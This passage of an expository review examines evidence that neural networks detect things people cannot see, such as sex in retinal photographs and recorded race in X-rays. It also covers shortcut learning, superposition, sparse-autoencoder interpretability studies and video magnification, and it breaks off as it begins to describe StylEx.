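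Researchers also tested a genetic explanation for how a network can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. Most women have two X chromosomes, one of which is inactive in each cell, and this might arrange the retina's receptors in a patchy pattern that a network could detect. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and should lack the pattern. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs of their retinas as female, so it was probably using some other feature.

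In an online quiz, 210 people took a tutorial on features such as vessel angles, practiced on 50 photographs with feedback, and then averaged 54% on 50 more. The ophthalmologists among them did no better than the rest. A score of 54% on single photographs corresponds to about 56% in a forced choice, so the difference in task explains little of the gap between this group and the ophthalmologists who scored 65.9%. Vessel angles may be less useful than the features in Delavari's lesson, or people taking a quiz at home may have tried less hard.

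Delavari and colleagues tested 14 possible differences between men's and women's retinas on 100 photographs, then retested the nine that looked promising on 400 new ones. Five appeared again. Men's retinal vessels had more branches, more junctions and a greater total length, and they covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The ring around the optic disc was darker in men. The differences were much smaller in the second set. The number of branches, for example, differed by 1.07 standard deviations in the first set and 0.27 in the second.

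The largest of the five verified differences was 0.30 standard deviations, enough for 58% correct answers in a forced choice. Combining all five would raise that to only about 65%, even if they were independent. Four of them describe the same vessels and surely overlap, so the true figure is probably lower. The people who scored 66% after the lesson may therefore have learned something else from the practice photographs.

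### Follow-ups in children and older adults

Yamashita's group has since repeated its measurements at other ages. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) report in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* that 42 measurements predicted sex with an AUC of 0.80 in 1,653 people aged 40 or over on the Japanese island of Kumejima. They acknowledge that the measurements may not fully capture the differences between the sexes, since Poplin's network did much better.

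The most informative follow-up is the 2023 study, in which Yamashita and colleagues photographed the same 109 schoolchildren every year from the age of 8.5 to 11.5. The AUC for distinguishing boys from girls was 0.56, 0.46, 0.66 and 0.73 in successive years, and the first two figures are compatible with guessing. Because the researchers photographed boys and girls with the same type of camera every year, equipment differences are unlikely to explain why the sexes became easier to tell apart around puberty. This is good evidence that at least some of the measured differences are biological.

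### What the gap between 0.80 and 0.97 implies

At age 11.5, only five of the 54 measurements differed significantly between boys and girls, and the two groups overlapped even on those five. Combining the measurements worked better than using any one of them because weak evidence adds up, as it does across the pixels of a faint pattern. If 20 independent measurements each separated the sexes by 0.25 standard deviations, each alone would allow 57% correct in a forced choice, and all 20 together would allow 79%. Reaching 97% would take about 113 such measurements, and more in practice because real measurements share some information.

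The gap between the measurements and the best network could therefore come from many small differences in things specialists see every day, such as the course of the vessels or the colour of the background, rather than from one striking feature they have overlooked. A doctor might be able to see each difference and still be unable to combine them.

Some of the gap may come from properties that a photograph records only indirectly. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* reports that the central retina is thinner in women, even after adjusting for eye length. Thickness is easier to measure in a scan that records depth, and *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes a classifier that identified sex with an AUC of 0.80 from photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans. Eye length probably contributes too. Among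 both men and women on Kumejima, those with more typically male measurements tended to have longer eyes, so a network could partly be detecting eye size.

The networks may also be using artefacts in the images. Dieck and colleagues mention a half-serious suggestion that Poplin's network was detecting traces of mascara or eyelashes. Korot's test at Moorfields cannot rule this out, because women at London hospitals also wear mascara. The results from schoolchildren make such traces an unlikely explanation for the measured differences, but do not show whether they supply the extra information that only the networks use.

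The two AUCs also come from different photographs of different people, so the difference between them shows only roughly how much remains unnamed. A better test would be to take the 42 measurements from the photographs that the best network classified, pair men and women whose measurements match, and see how well the network could still tell them apart. If its accuracy hardly fell, it would have to be relying mostly on something other than those measurements.

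Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) reports that Ipek Oruç, who led Delavari's group, takes people's failure to reach 100% after the lesson as a sign that there are more differences to discover. The networks' scores are better evidence for this, because people may not have made full use of the differences they had just learned.

### Recorded race from X-rays

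Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict the race that patients had reported. They define race as a social category rather than a biological one. According to the paper, radiologists widely assume that it is almost impossible to identify from medical images. The networks did so with high accuracy, often on images from hospitals that had supplied none of the training data:

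| Images | AUC, same source | AUC, outside source |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.94–0.99 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | 0.92 | not tested |
| Mammograms | 0.81 | not tested |

The chest X-rays came from Asian, Black and White patients, while the other tests compared only Black and White patients.

The researchers then tried to predict race from possible explanations alone. Body-mass index gave an AUC of 0.55. Breast density gave 0.54, or 0.61 when combined with age. The diseases on a patient's record gave at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Bone density was another possible explanation, since it differs on average between Black and White patients, but the AUC was still 0.94 to 0.96 when the researchers limited the brightness of the X-rays to hide the densest bone.

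These results rule out each explanation as the main one, but many weak clues could still add up, as they do in the retina. It would take more than 200 independent clues as weak as body-mass index to reach an AUC of 0.97, and an X-ray contains many measurable details that nobody writes in a patient's record. A network trained on patients with an equal distribution of diseases reached an AUC of only 0.75, which fits less well with the other results. Balancing the diseases may have left it with too few images to learn from, but disease could also matter more than it appeared to in the other tests.

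### Filtered images that look empty

Any image is a sum of striped patterns, from very coarse to very fine. A low-pass filter keeps the coarse ones and leaves a blur, while a high-pass filter keeps the fine ones and leaves faint edges and texture. Gichoya and colleagues trained networks on X-rays filtered to various degrees. The networks performed well on low-pass images until the blur was extreme, and on high-pass images even when they contained no recognisable anatomy. The radiologists on the team could not tell that these last images were X-rays.

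The information was also spread across the picture. In most cases a network did almost as well with one-ninth of the image as with all of it, and removing any single ninth made little difference. This is evidence against a simple clue in one place, such as a marker in a corner. When the researchers shrank the X-rays to 4 × 4 pixels, the AUC was still better than chance. Sixteen pixels are too few to show a rib, but enough to show roughly how much of the picture the chest fills and how bright the image is.

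The filtering experiments show that both coarse and fine patterns contain information about race, but not which patterns a network uses when given the unfiltered image. The fine patterns might include non-robust features like those Mouton and colleagues found in chest X-rays.

These results are also weak evidence about human vision. The radiologists described how the filtered images looked to them but did not take a forced-choice test, and more contrast might have brought out the edges. More importantly, Gichoya and colleagues did not test whether anyone could recognise race in the original X-rays. The claim that experts cannot do so rests on what radiologists believe about their own abilities. Ophthalmologists similarly believed that they could not tell a patient's sex from the retina, and a short lesson showed that this was partly wrong.

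### How the hospital takes the picture

Gichoya and colleagues argue that differences in imaging are unlikely to explain their results. Within each of two datasets, patients were imaged in the same locations by the same process, presumably regardless of race, and networks trained on images from a single type of equipment still did well.

William Lotter (2024) examined that presumption in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, using the same two public collections of chest X-rays. Technical settings, including how much of the body the picture covered and how software had processed its range of brightness, affected which race the networks predicted. The effect partly reflected differences in how the hospitals had imaged patients of different races. For instance, one group might more often need a portable machine at the bedside, which leaves traces in the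 picture.

Lotter's results make it unsafe to assume that whatever signal remains after removing body-mass index and bone density must be anatomy. They do not show that settings account for all or even most of the networks' accuracy. The differences in settings could also vary between hospitals, yet the networks did well on outside images.

### Whether a disease classifier uses race

A network trained to detect disease might also pick up a patient's race, which could influence its diagnosis. To investigate this, Gichoya and colleagues took such a network, kept its earlier layers fixed and trained a new last layer to predict race. The modified network could predict race, and they concluded that disease classifiers risk using it in their decisions.

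Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed that this test cannot support that conclusion. They repeated it with several sets of fixed layers, on one of the public collections:

| What the earlier layers had learned | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Disease, from X-rays of all patients | 0.78–0.80 |
| Disease, from X-rays of White patients only | 0.77–0.79 |
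| Everyday objects, from ordinary photographs | 0.77–0.79 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.67–0.75 |

A new last layer trained to predict race did just as well with features from a network that had never been trained on X-rays as with features from the disease classifier. The layer had learned to extract information about race, so its success did not show that the disease classifier had been using that information.

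Glocker and colleagues illustrate the problem using symbols that vary in colour and shape. Suppose a network measures two quantities, a and b, and that a symbol's colour depends on a + b while its shape depends on a − b. The network needs both quantities to identify the colour. A new last layer could identify the shape perfectly from the same quantities, even though the network did not use shape to identify the colour. Similarly, the classifier that Haynes and Rees trained on brain scans does not show that the brain used the information the classifier detected.

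To check whether the disease classifier actually used race, the researchers examined how its internal activity varied between patients. The main direction of variation separated sick patients from healthy ones but showed no obvious pattern for race or sex. They also trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together. It predicted race much better than was possible from the fixed disease features, but its accuracy for disease hardly changed.

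The researchers found no strong evidence that the classifier used race, but they did not rule it out. In some statistical tests, its answers were associated with race, and it was worse at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients. On a test set balanced for race, age and disease, it detected the fluid in 72% of Black patients who had it, compared with 78% of White patients. Poorer labels for some groups could have produced that difference even if the network did not use race.

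### Beer, beans and smoking

A *shortcut* is a pattern that predicts the label in a particular set of images but has little to do with what researchers want to learn. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed how easily networks find shortcuts. They trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans, and the AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

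Knees almost certainly do not show what people eat and drink. Hill and colleagues traced the networks' success to other variables that were correlated with diet and detectable in the images, and found that preprocessing the X-rays was not enough to remove their traces. The AUC for predicting beer drinking is about as high as the AUC for predicting sex in the smaller retinal studies, so an AUC of that size is not enough to show that researchers have discovered a new sign in the body.

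In the Kumejima data, 582 of the 838 men were recorded as smokers, compared with 123 of the 815 women. A classifier that detected only sex, and called every man a smoker, would find 83% of the smokers and wrongly include 27% of the non-smokers. Its AUC would be 0.78, even if smoking left no trace in the eye. Yamashita and colleagues found in their own measurements that smokers' retinas looked more typically male than those of non-smokers, but the difference disappeared when they compared men with men and women with women.

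### A checklist for claims about what people cannot see

A researcher who claims that a machine sees something people cannot should be able to provide four kinds of evidence:

1. The classifier works on images from other hospitals and other machines, and none of the patients were in the training set. This excludes the quirks of one collection. It does not exclude an artefact that accompanies the label everywhere, as mascara might.
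2. Other differences between the groups do not explain the score. Researchers can match the groups, as Delavari's 2025 study did, or measure how well the other differences predict the label on their own. The list should include the machine, the patient's position and the processing of the image, as well as age and disease.
3. People have attempted the same task on the same images, preferably as a forced choice. Specialists' opinions are a poor substitute, especially since radiologists may detect more than they report. A claim that people cannot see the difference at all also requires an odd-one-out test.
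4. People have tried again after training, with feedback during practice and new images in the test. A higher score shows that at least part of the difference was visible. If the score stays at chance, the lesson may have described the wrong feature.

The main studies meet these requirements to different degrees:

| Study | Outside images | Other explanations | People before training | People after training |
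|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korot and colleagues | Yes | Checked eye disease | Not tested | Not tested |
| Delavari and colleagues, 2023 | No | Excluded diseased eyes | 52% | 66% |
| Delavari and colleagues, 2025 | No | Matched four variables | Not tested | Not tested |
| Dieck and colleagues | No | Reduced colour differences | Not tested | 54% |
| Gichoya and colleagues | Yes | Tested many | Not tested | Not tested |

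For sex in the retina, the studies together cover all four requirements, but no single network and set of photographs has been tested on all of them. The studies support the claim that the best networks use more information than people have so far learned to use. For race, the evidence that networks can identify it from X-rays is stronger than the evidence that radiologists cannot. Testing radiologists on pairs of X-rays before and after a lesson would be a cheap way to find out whether they can see any of the difference.

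## Features inside vision models that people cannot name

Blurring an X-ray or covering part of it can show roughly where a network finds its information, but not what it measures there. To find that out, researchers look inside the network and try to name its features, which may be single units or directions (patterns of activity across several units). This matters because doctors would have more reason to trust a pneumonia detector that relied on cloudy patches in the lungs than one that relied on the lettering a particular hospital prints on its X-rays.

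In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah argues that testing a model covers only the problems somebody thought to test for. Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had examined the units of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Some units responded to signs of pregnancy, mental illness or a particular religion, so CLIP could in principle discriminate on grounds that few testers would have checked. Olah would never have guessed that about 5% of the model's last layer concerned geography.

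Nobody can run this kind of check on a feature they cannot name. Engineers can still switch the feature off and see which of the model's answers change, but that tells them little about how the feature will respond to images they have not tried.

### Superposition

Naming units one at a time often fails because many units are *polysemantic*, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is *superposition*. A network can store more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping patterns of activity. In this made-up example, two units store three features:

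| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Wheels | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Water | 0 | −1 |

Unit 2 responds equally to fur and to wheels, so no single name fits it. The network can still tell the features apart. To measure one, it multiplies each unit's activity by the number in that feature's row, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. A picture that contains only fur produces the activity (0.87, 0.5), which gives:

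- fur: 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 1
- wheels: −0.87 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ −0.5, which becomes 0
- water: 0 × 0.87 − 1 × 0.5 = −0.5, which becomes 0

If fur and wheels appear together, the activity is (0, 1), and each measures only 0.5. Researchers call this kind of error *interference*. It is tolerable as long as most images contain only a few of the many things the network can recognise.

How much interference occurs depends on which features appear together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference between two features as

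overlap × share of inputs with both features × average product of their strengths

Fur and wheels have an overlap of −0.5, the sum of the products of matching entries in their rows. If both appear at full strength in 1% of images, the effective interference is −0.005. If they appear together in 20% of images, it is −0.1. Two features in a network can therefore overlap heavily with little effective interference if they rarely appear in the same image, as with coral and snow.

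### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that tries to recover the separate features. It rewrites the activity of the units as a combination of a few features from a long list. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, describe a common version. If x is the list of unit activities, the autoencoder calculates

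z = max(0, E·(x − b) + c)

x̂ = D·z + b

The first line gives every feature on the list a value. The second multiplies each feature's direction, stored in D, by its value and adds the results to rebuild the original activity. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to reduce the squared difference between x and x̂, plus a penalty on the total of the values in z. The penalty pushes most of these values to zero. In the example with fur and wheels, a picture of fur activates both units, but an autoencoder that had found the direction for fur could describe that activity with one value. The penalty therefore favours the original features over the units.

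The output is a list of unnamed directions. Researchers usually name each one by looking at the images that give it the highest values.

### High-low frequency detectors

Individual units provide some of the best evidence that a feature can be plainly visible and still lack a name. While cataloguing the early layers of an image classifier called InceptionV1, researchers found 15 units in one layer that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth shading on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) gives the example of a hummingbird's tiny head feathers against a blurred background. The units also respond to boundaries within a single object, such as where the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen.

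To check this description, the researchers started with random noise and adjusted it until a unit responded as strongly as possible. The result always had fine detail on one side and little on the other. They then drew artificial patterns with the same kind of contrast, rotated them, and varied how much finer one side was. Each unit responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and together these ranges covered the full circle.

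The connections between layers show how the detectors work. In the layers before them, one group of units responds to fine textures in general and another to coarse ones. On one side of a detector's area, the fine group excites it and the coarse group inhibits it. On the other side, the roles reverse. The next layer uses the detectors mainly to find where objects end. Of the 20 units there with the strongest connections to the detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. A change in texture can reveal a boundary such as the outline of a green bird against green leaves.

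The researchers found similar detectors in three networks with other designs, each about a third of the way through the layers. Olah had never heard anyone predict them. People can easily tell a sharp feather from a blurred leaf, and photographers call the look of an out-of-focus background *bokeh*. But nobody had thought of the transition from sharp to blurred as a feature in its own right, though a short phrase was enough to describe it once somebody did.

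### The same pattern in the brains of mice

Olah uses *universality* to mean that networks with different designs and training images develop the same features. The strong version is that brains have these features too, and that they are basic building blocks of vision. Olah finds this tempting but calls such ideas "purely supposition".

Five years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) reported something very similar in mice, in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They recorded from neurons in V1 and trained a model to predict the responses. They then used the model to create varied images that should strongly activate a particular neuron, and checked the predictions in living mice. Some neurons had receptive fields with two parts. One part responded best to a fine texture, regardless of the exact position of its details, and the other to a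 coarse pattern in a fixed position. In a University of Göttingen press release, Andreas Tolias, one of the researchers, explains that classic V1 cells respond to edges where brightness changes, whereas these neurons respond to edges where texture or fineness changes.

The match is impressive because Olah had discussed finding these detectors in brains before anyone reported them. The check in living mice also makes it unlikely that the pattern was an artefact of the model. But this is one feature, from an early stage of vision, in an animal with much blurrier sight than ours, and it is still unknown whether human brains have it. Mice and networks may also have developed the same feature because both have to separate objects from backgrounds.

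The evidence for universality is weaker in later layers. Olah notes that networks trained on photographs of buildings and scenes develop units for viewing angles, while those trained on ordinary objects develop units for dogs and cats. Even in early layers, the resemblance between networks depends partly on how people sort the units. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes many of its groups of units as "categories of convenience".

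### Testing whether people understand a feature

People can find something in common among any few pictures, so researchers need a way to check these guesses. In 2017 David Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, which uses photographs in which people have labelled every pixel that belongs to certain concepts. The program compares these areas with the areas that activate each unit, and gives the unit a concept's name if the two match closely enough. The method can only assign names from its list, so a high-low frequency detector would count as having no meaning that people recognise unless the list included transitions from fine to coarse texture.

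In 2021 Judy Borowski and colleagues tested people instead of using the list. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. In 2023 Roland Zimmermann and colleagues used this forced-choice test on 80 units from each of nine models and concluded that more capable models are not necessarily easier to understand.

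The test is flawed because people can often answer by elimination. If the weak examples show corn, and one of the two new images does too, the other is the better choice, even for someone with no idea what the unit responds to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* by replacing the strong examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should then have been right about 50% of the time, by guessing, but they were right 60.0% of the time for a network called ResNet-50 and 53.6% for another, ViT-B/32.

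Zimmermann's group had found ResNet-50 slightly easier to understand than ViT-B/32, with a score of 83% against 80%. When Colin and colleagues subtracted the control scores, the order reversed, with ResNet-50 about 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26. However, subtracting percentages is only one way to correct for the baseline. If the strong and weak examples provide independent evidence, the square of their combined d′ is the sum of the squares of their separate d′ values. Removing the baseline on that assumption puts ResNet-50 ahead, with a d′ of 1.30 against 1.18. The control shows that the old scores were too high, but it does not settle which network is easier to understand.

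### Where a feature is and what it is

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that had no wrong image to eliminate. They used six *vision transformers*, networks that cut an image into patches and relate every patch to the others. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from labelled photographs. The other four were *foundation models*, which people adapt to many uses. CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone.

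The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the final layer of each model. For each of 559 photographs, they selected the three features that contributed most to the model's classification. Participants saw a synthetic image that activated the feature, nine photographs that did so strongly, and heatmaps showing where in each photograph the feature was active. They then did one of two tasks:

- In the *where* task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. Clicking where the activity was average for that photograph earned 50 points, and clicking on the peak earned 100.
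- In the *what* task, they described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A version of CLIP scored how well the description fitted the parts of the photographs that activated the feature (plausibility). Another program scored how similar different people's descriptions were (agreement).

The results come from about 13,400 responses by 377 people who passed attention and comprehension checks. A description of some other feature would have a plausibility of about 0.19.

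| Model | Where | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (labels) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (labels) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models, which are about the same size, on every measure except confidence. This may be partly because it was trained on categories that already had names. A feature that helps a network recognise a mud turtle is likely to be part of a mud turtle, or something found near one.

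People felt most confident about the features of DINOv2, although these features scored lowest on location and agreement. Nine similar photographs can easily suggest a convincing but wrong description. An engineer who relies on such a description might be worse off than one who knows the feature has no name.

The where task may also overstate how well people understand a feature, because someone who always clicked on the main object would often be right without understanding it. Repeating the task with uninformative examples, the control that exposed the flaw in the older test, would show how much this inflates scores.

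### What makes features easier to understand

The best predictor of a model's scores was how concentrated its features were. Models whose features were active in small areas did better on both tasks, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.99 (1 means that two rankings are identical). Random clicks earn about 35 points on average if only a fifth of a photograph has above-average activity, compared with 50 if half of it does, so these models did not do better simply because the scoring favours small areas.

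Models also scored higher if they grouped things broadly as people do, for example by treating a buffalo as more like a spider than like grass. The correlations were about 0.85 for one set of human judgements, but weaker and not statistically significant for a second set. Neither agreeing with people about finer differences, such as those between two butterflies, nor relying on the same parts of an image as people predicted the scores.

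Colin and colleagues conclude that how well people understand a model's features has little to do with how well the model performs, but they compared only six models, too few to establish this. The correlations between how well people understood the features and the models' accuracy at classifying images and outlining objects were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, but none was statistically significant. More capable models might well have features that are harder to understand, which a larger study could test.

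### Why a feature may have no name

Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. These would resemble the alien features that Buckner describes. But people may fail to name a feature because no word for it exists, because they cannot see the pattern, because the researchers displayed it badly, or because the feature is an artifact of the autoencoder.

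If people lacked only a word for a feature, they would still be able to point to it. Colin and colleagues found some features that people could locate but not describe, and a new word might be all that is missing for these. But models with low scores for description mostly had low scores for location too, so a shortage of words probably does not explain much of the difference between models.

A poor choice of example images can hide a feature that people would otherwise recognise. Stevens and colleagues found a feature in DINOv2 that was active in pictures of Brazil, but the photographs that activated it most in a large collection were of lamps. People might call it "Brazil" or "lamp" depending on which set they saw. The strongest examples are a small and unusual sample of the images that activate a feature, so adding weaker examples and near misses could correct a false impression.

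Heatmaps are also uncertain. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, every model's score fell by 6 to 14 points, though ViT-B still came first. If people score higher on the same feature with a better display, they were always able to understand it. Poor displays may lower scores most for diffuse features, since a heatmap that covers half a street scene gives little idea of what matters in it.

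### Features that appear in only one run

An autoencoder that starts from different random weights may produce a different list of features. Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each model and counted features from the two lists as a match if their directions were less than 60 degrees apart. Unrelated directions are almost never that close in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but features nearly 60 degrees apart are far from identical. Even with this loose threshold, only about half the features of CLIP and DINOv3 had a match, compared with 84% for DINOv2. Costa and Tolooshams cite several other studies in which repeated runs produced different features.

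A feature that matches no named concept may still represent something familiar. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, describe several ways in which autoencoders divide up the same information differently. One autoencoder might have a single feature for a bird's striped belly, while another has one for stripes and one for bellies. A general feature can also develop gaps that more specialised features fill, so that a feature for birds does not activate whenever a feature for owls does. The general feature would then be hard to name, even though "bird" and "owl" are ordinary words.

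Unstable features do not explain why people did worse with some models. DINOv2 had the largest share of stable features and the lowest location score. When Colin and colleagues counted only the stable features, no model's location score changed by more than 3.3 points.

A stable feature may still be an artefact, because two runs of the same method can make the same mistake. Researchers therefore also need tests that an autoencoder with meaningless features would fail. Klotz and colleagues tried several existing measures on an autoencoder with random weights. It scored almost the same as trained autoencoders on one measure of whether each feature responds to similar images, and well above them on a measure of how well an autoencoder preserves similarities between images.

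### Adversarial perturbations as mixtures of features

Some features may be hard to name because they depend on patterns that are too faint to see. Researchers could test this by altering photographs just enough to change a feature's activity, then asking people to pick the odd one out. If people did no better than chance, they would be unable to see the change, and a better name for the feature would not help.

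Superposition may be another reason why people cannot name the patterns that mislead classifiers. Gorton and Lewis argue that an adversarial perturbation changes a feature through the many others that overlap with it. Suppose a feature for dogs has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 100 unrelated features. Raising one of these by 0.1 raises the dog feature by only 0.005, but raising all 100 by 0.1 raises it by 0.5. The image would then contain faint traces of a hundred things unrelated to dogs, so there would be no single pattern to name, even if each of the hundred features had a name.

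They tested this on small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. The rarer the features were in the training data, the more of them a network stored, and networks with more superposition were generally easier to mislead. Adversarial training reduced superposition. The researchers could therefore show that, in these small networks, superposition and how easily a network is misled affect each other.

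The evidence from real image classifiers is less direct because nobody can yet control or exactly measure their superposition. Gorton and Lewis used the error of a sparse autoencoder to estimate it. Autoencoders rebuilt the activity of robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But a robust network might instead store fewer features. In a network with 100 units, activity from 50 features would be easier to rebuild than activity from 100, even if no features overlapped in either case.

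They also counted how many features were active in the last stage of an ordinary classifier. The average was 126 for normal photographs, 128 after a simple attack and 351 after a stronger attack that changed the image in many steps. The last figure fits the idea that a perturbation activates many unrelated features, though an unusual image might activate more features for other reasons. Superposition is probably one cause of adversarial examples, but these experiments cannot show how important it is.

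### A model with features that match words

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) obtained a much more encouraging result by changing how the model learns. They trained a version of CLIP whose own output was a long list of features, most of them inactive, rather than training an autoencoder on a finished model. To do this, they changed the model's last step to output 55,296 numbers instead of 768 and to replace negative numbers with zero. In the version they examined most closely, about 0.5% of the features were active at a time. Its average accuracy on six sets of images was 75.1%, the same as an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison.

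Because CLIP processes text as well as images, the researchers could look for names automatically. They fed the model 98,619 words and 80,000 images, and listed the words and images that activated each feature most. For most features, the two lists were closely related. One feature, for example, responded to the text "dog" and to photographs of dogs, abstract dog logos and pictures of the written word.

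This is consistent with the low scores that Colin and colleagues found for ordinary CLIP. Training rewarded the new model for producing similar outputs for a picture and its caption. A property that captions never mention, such as a transition from fine to coarse texture, would do little to help it match the two. This may be why the model has so many features with names. An earlier group trained autoencoders on the outputs of ordinary CLIP and found that most of the features responded only to images or only to text.

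### Whether a matching word is a correct description

Some word on a list of 98,619 will always activate a feature more than the rest, so having a top word proves little. The similarity between the top words and the top images is better evidence, but it leaves out everything else that activates the feature. One feature that Qin and colleagues call "British" responds to banknotes, buildings and food, while its top words are mostly city names. Another, "dog rose", also responds to rose hips. Early in training it responded to red fruits and various animals, and halfway through it responded mainly to rose hips.

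Changing a feature's activity can show whether its name describes what it does. Qin and colleagues connected their model to a language model that described pictures. When they suppressed the features for "dog" and raised those for "cat", the description of a dog became a description of a cat. Stevens and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to suppress features such as "sand" in a program that labels the parts of a scene, and the labels for everything else stayed the same. These experiments show that the features affect the output roughly as expected from their names, but don't rule out that things other than sand or cats also activate them.

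To find out what activates a feature, researchers need to change the picture. A feature that responds to waves would match the label "surfboard" quite well, because people usually photograph surfboards in the sea. If researchers removed the surfboard and left the waves, the feature would stay active, which would show that the label was wrong.

To test autoencoder features, Klotz and colleagues first matched them to labels that people had given to photographs. They then used an image generator to make one change at a time, such as giving a bird a spotted breast or removing an umbrella from a street, and checked the results by hand. Features from trained autoencoders responded to the changes much more reliably than features from an untrained one, which indicates that many of the matches were meaningful.

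However, a better match sometimes came with a worse response. With one common type of autoencoder trained on pictures of birds, lengthening the list of features to 2,048 improved the match with people's labels, even after the researchers allowed for chance. But the response to edited pictures was best with a much shorter list and fell sharply as the list grew. The longer lists presumably contained more features that, like the waves, tended to accompany the labelled property without depending on it.

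A name should also let someone who has never seen the feature's top images predict what will activate it. Researchers could give one group of people the name "dog rose" and another group a fuller description, then ask both which of two new photographs activates the feature more. Some pairs should be ones where the name is likely to mislead, such as a photograph of a branch of rose hips and one of some other white flower. If the fuller description led to better predictions, people would have seen something in the images that the name left out.

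## Turning machine features into something people can see or learn

A better description of a feature is of little use to people who cannot see it. If the feature is too faint, a program may be able to amplify it. If it is mixed with others in a picture, a program may be able to change only that feature, so that people can compare the picture before and after. People who can see a feature but do not know how to use it can practise with it, and a new word for it may help them remember and discuss it.

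### Magnifying a pulse

Each heartbeat makes the skin of the face slightly redder, but the change is too small to see. *Eulerian Video Magnification for Revealing Subtle Changes in the World* (Wu, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) describes a program that makes the change visible in an ordinary video. The program follows the colour at each point over time and keeps only the changes that repeat at about the rate of a heartbeat. It multiplies these changes and adds them back to the video.

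Suppose the redness of a patch of skin averages 150 on a scale from 0 to 255, and a pulse of one beat per second moves it up and down by 0.1. With a multiplier of 100, the program would produce these values:

| Time in seconds | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original redness | 150 | 150.1 | 150 | 149.9 | 150 |
| Change at the chosen rate | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Change × 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
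| Added back to the original | 150 | 160.1 | 150 | 139.9 | 150 |

The difference between the reddest and palest moments grows from 0.2 levels to 20.2, which is easy to see. Without the filter, the program would also multiply the skin's average colour and any gradual change in lighting.

The program also multiplies the camera's noise. If the noise at each pixel has a standard deviation of 2 levels, multiplying it by 100 would hide the pulse. Averaging 10,000 neighbouring pixels first reduces the noise to 2/√10,000, or 0.02 levels, which becomes 2 levels after multiplication. When Wu and colleagues added noise to their video of a face, the pulse stayed hidden until they averaged over a much larger area. However, averaging makes it harder to tell exactly where the colour changes.

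For the face, they kept only the changes that repeated 50 to 60 times per minute and multiplied them by about 100. Random noise passed through such a narrow filter also rises and falls about once a second, so a pulsing face alone does not prove that the program has found a pulse. In a video of a newborn, however, the heart rate and the shape of the signal matched readings from a hospital monitor.

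The same method magnifies small movements. When an edge shifts slightly, the pixels along it become lighter or darker in proportion to the shift, so multiplying these changes makes the edge appear to move further. The method starts to produce artefacts once the magnified movement exceeds about one-eighth of a cycle of the pattern. For example, stripes that repeat every 80 pixels and move by 0.1 pixels can appear to move by up to about 10 pixels before this happens. Wu and colleagues used the method to reveal a camera shaking as its internal mirror flipped, then confirmed the movement by attaching a laser pointer to the camera and watching the dot shake four metres away.

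### Changing a picture until the classifier changes its answer

To magnify a pulse, researchers need to know roughly how fast a heart beats. When a classifier detects something unexpected in a photograph, they may not know what to magnify. They can instead make a *counterfactual image*, a version of the photograph altered so that the classifier gives a different answer. An adversarial perturbation also changes the answer, but people can rarely make sense of it, so researchers use an image generator trained on similar pictures, whose changes tend to look natural.

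*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced a method called StylEx, which works as follows:

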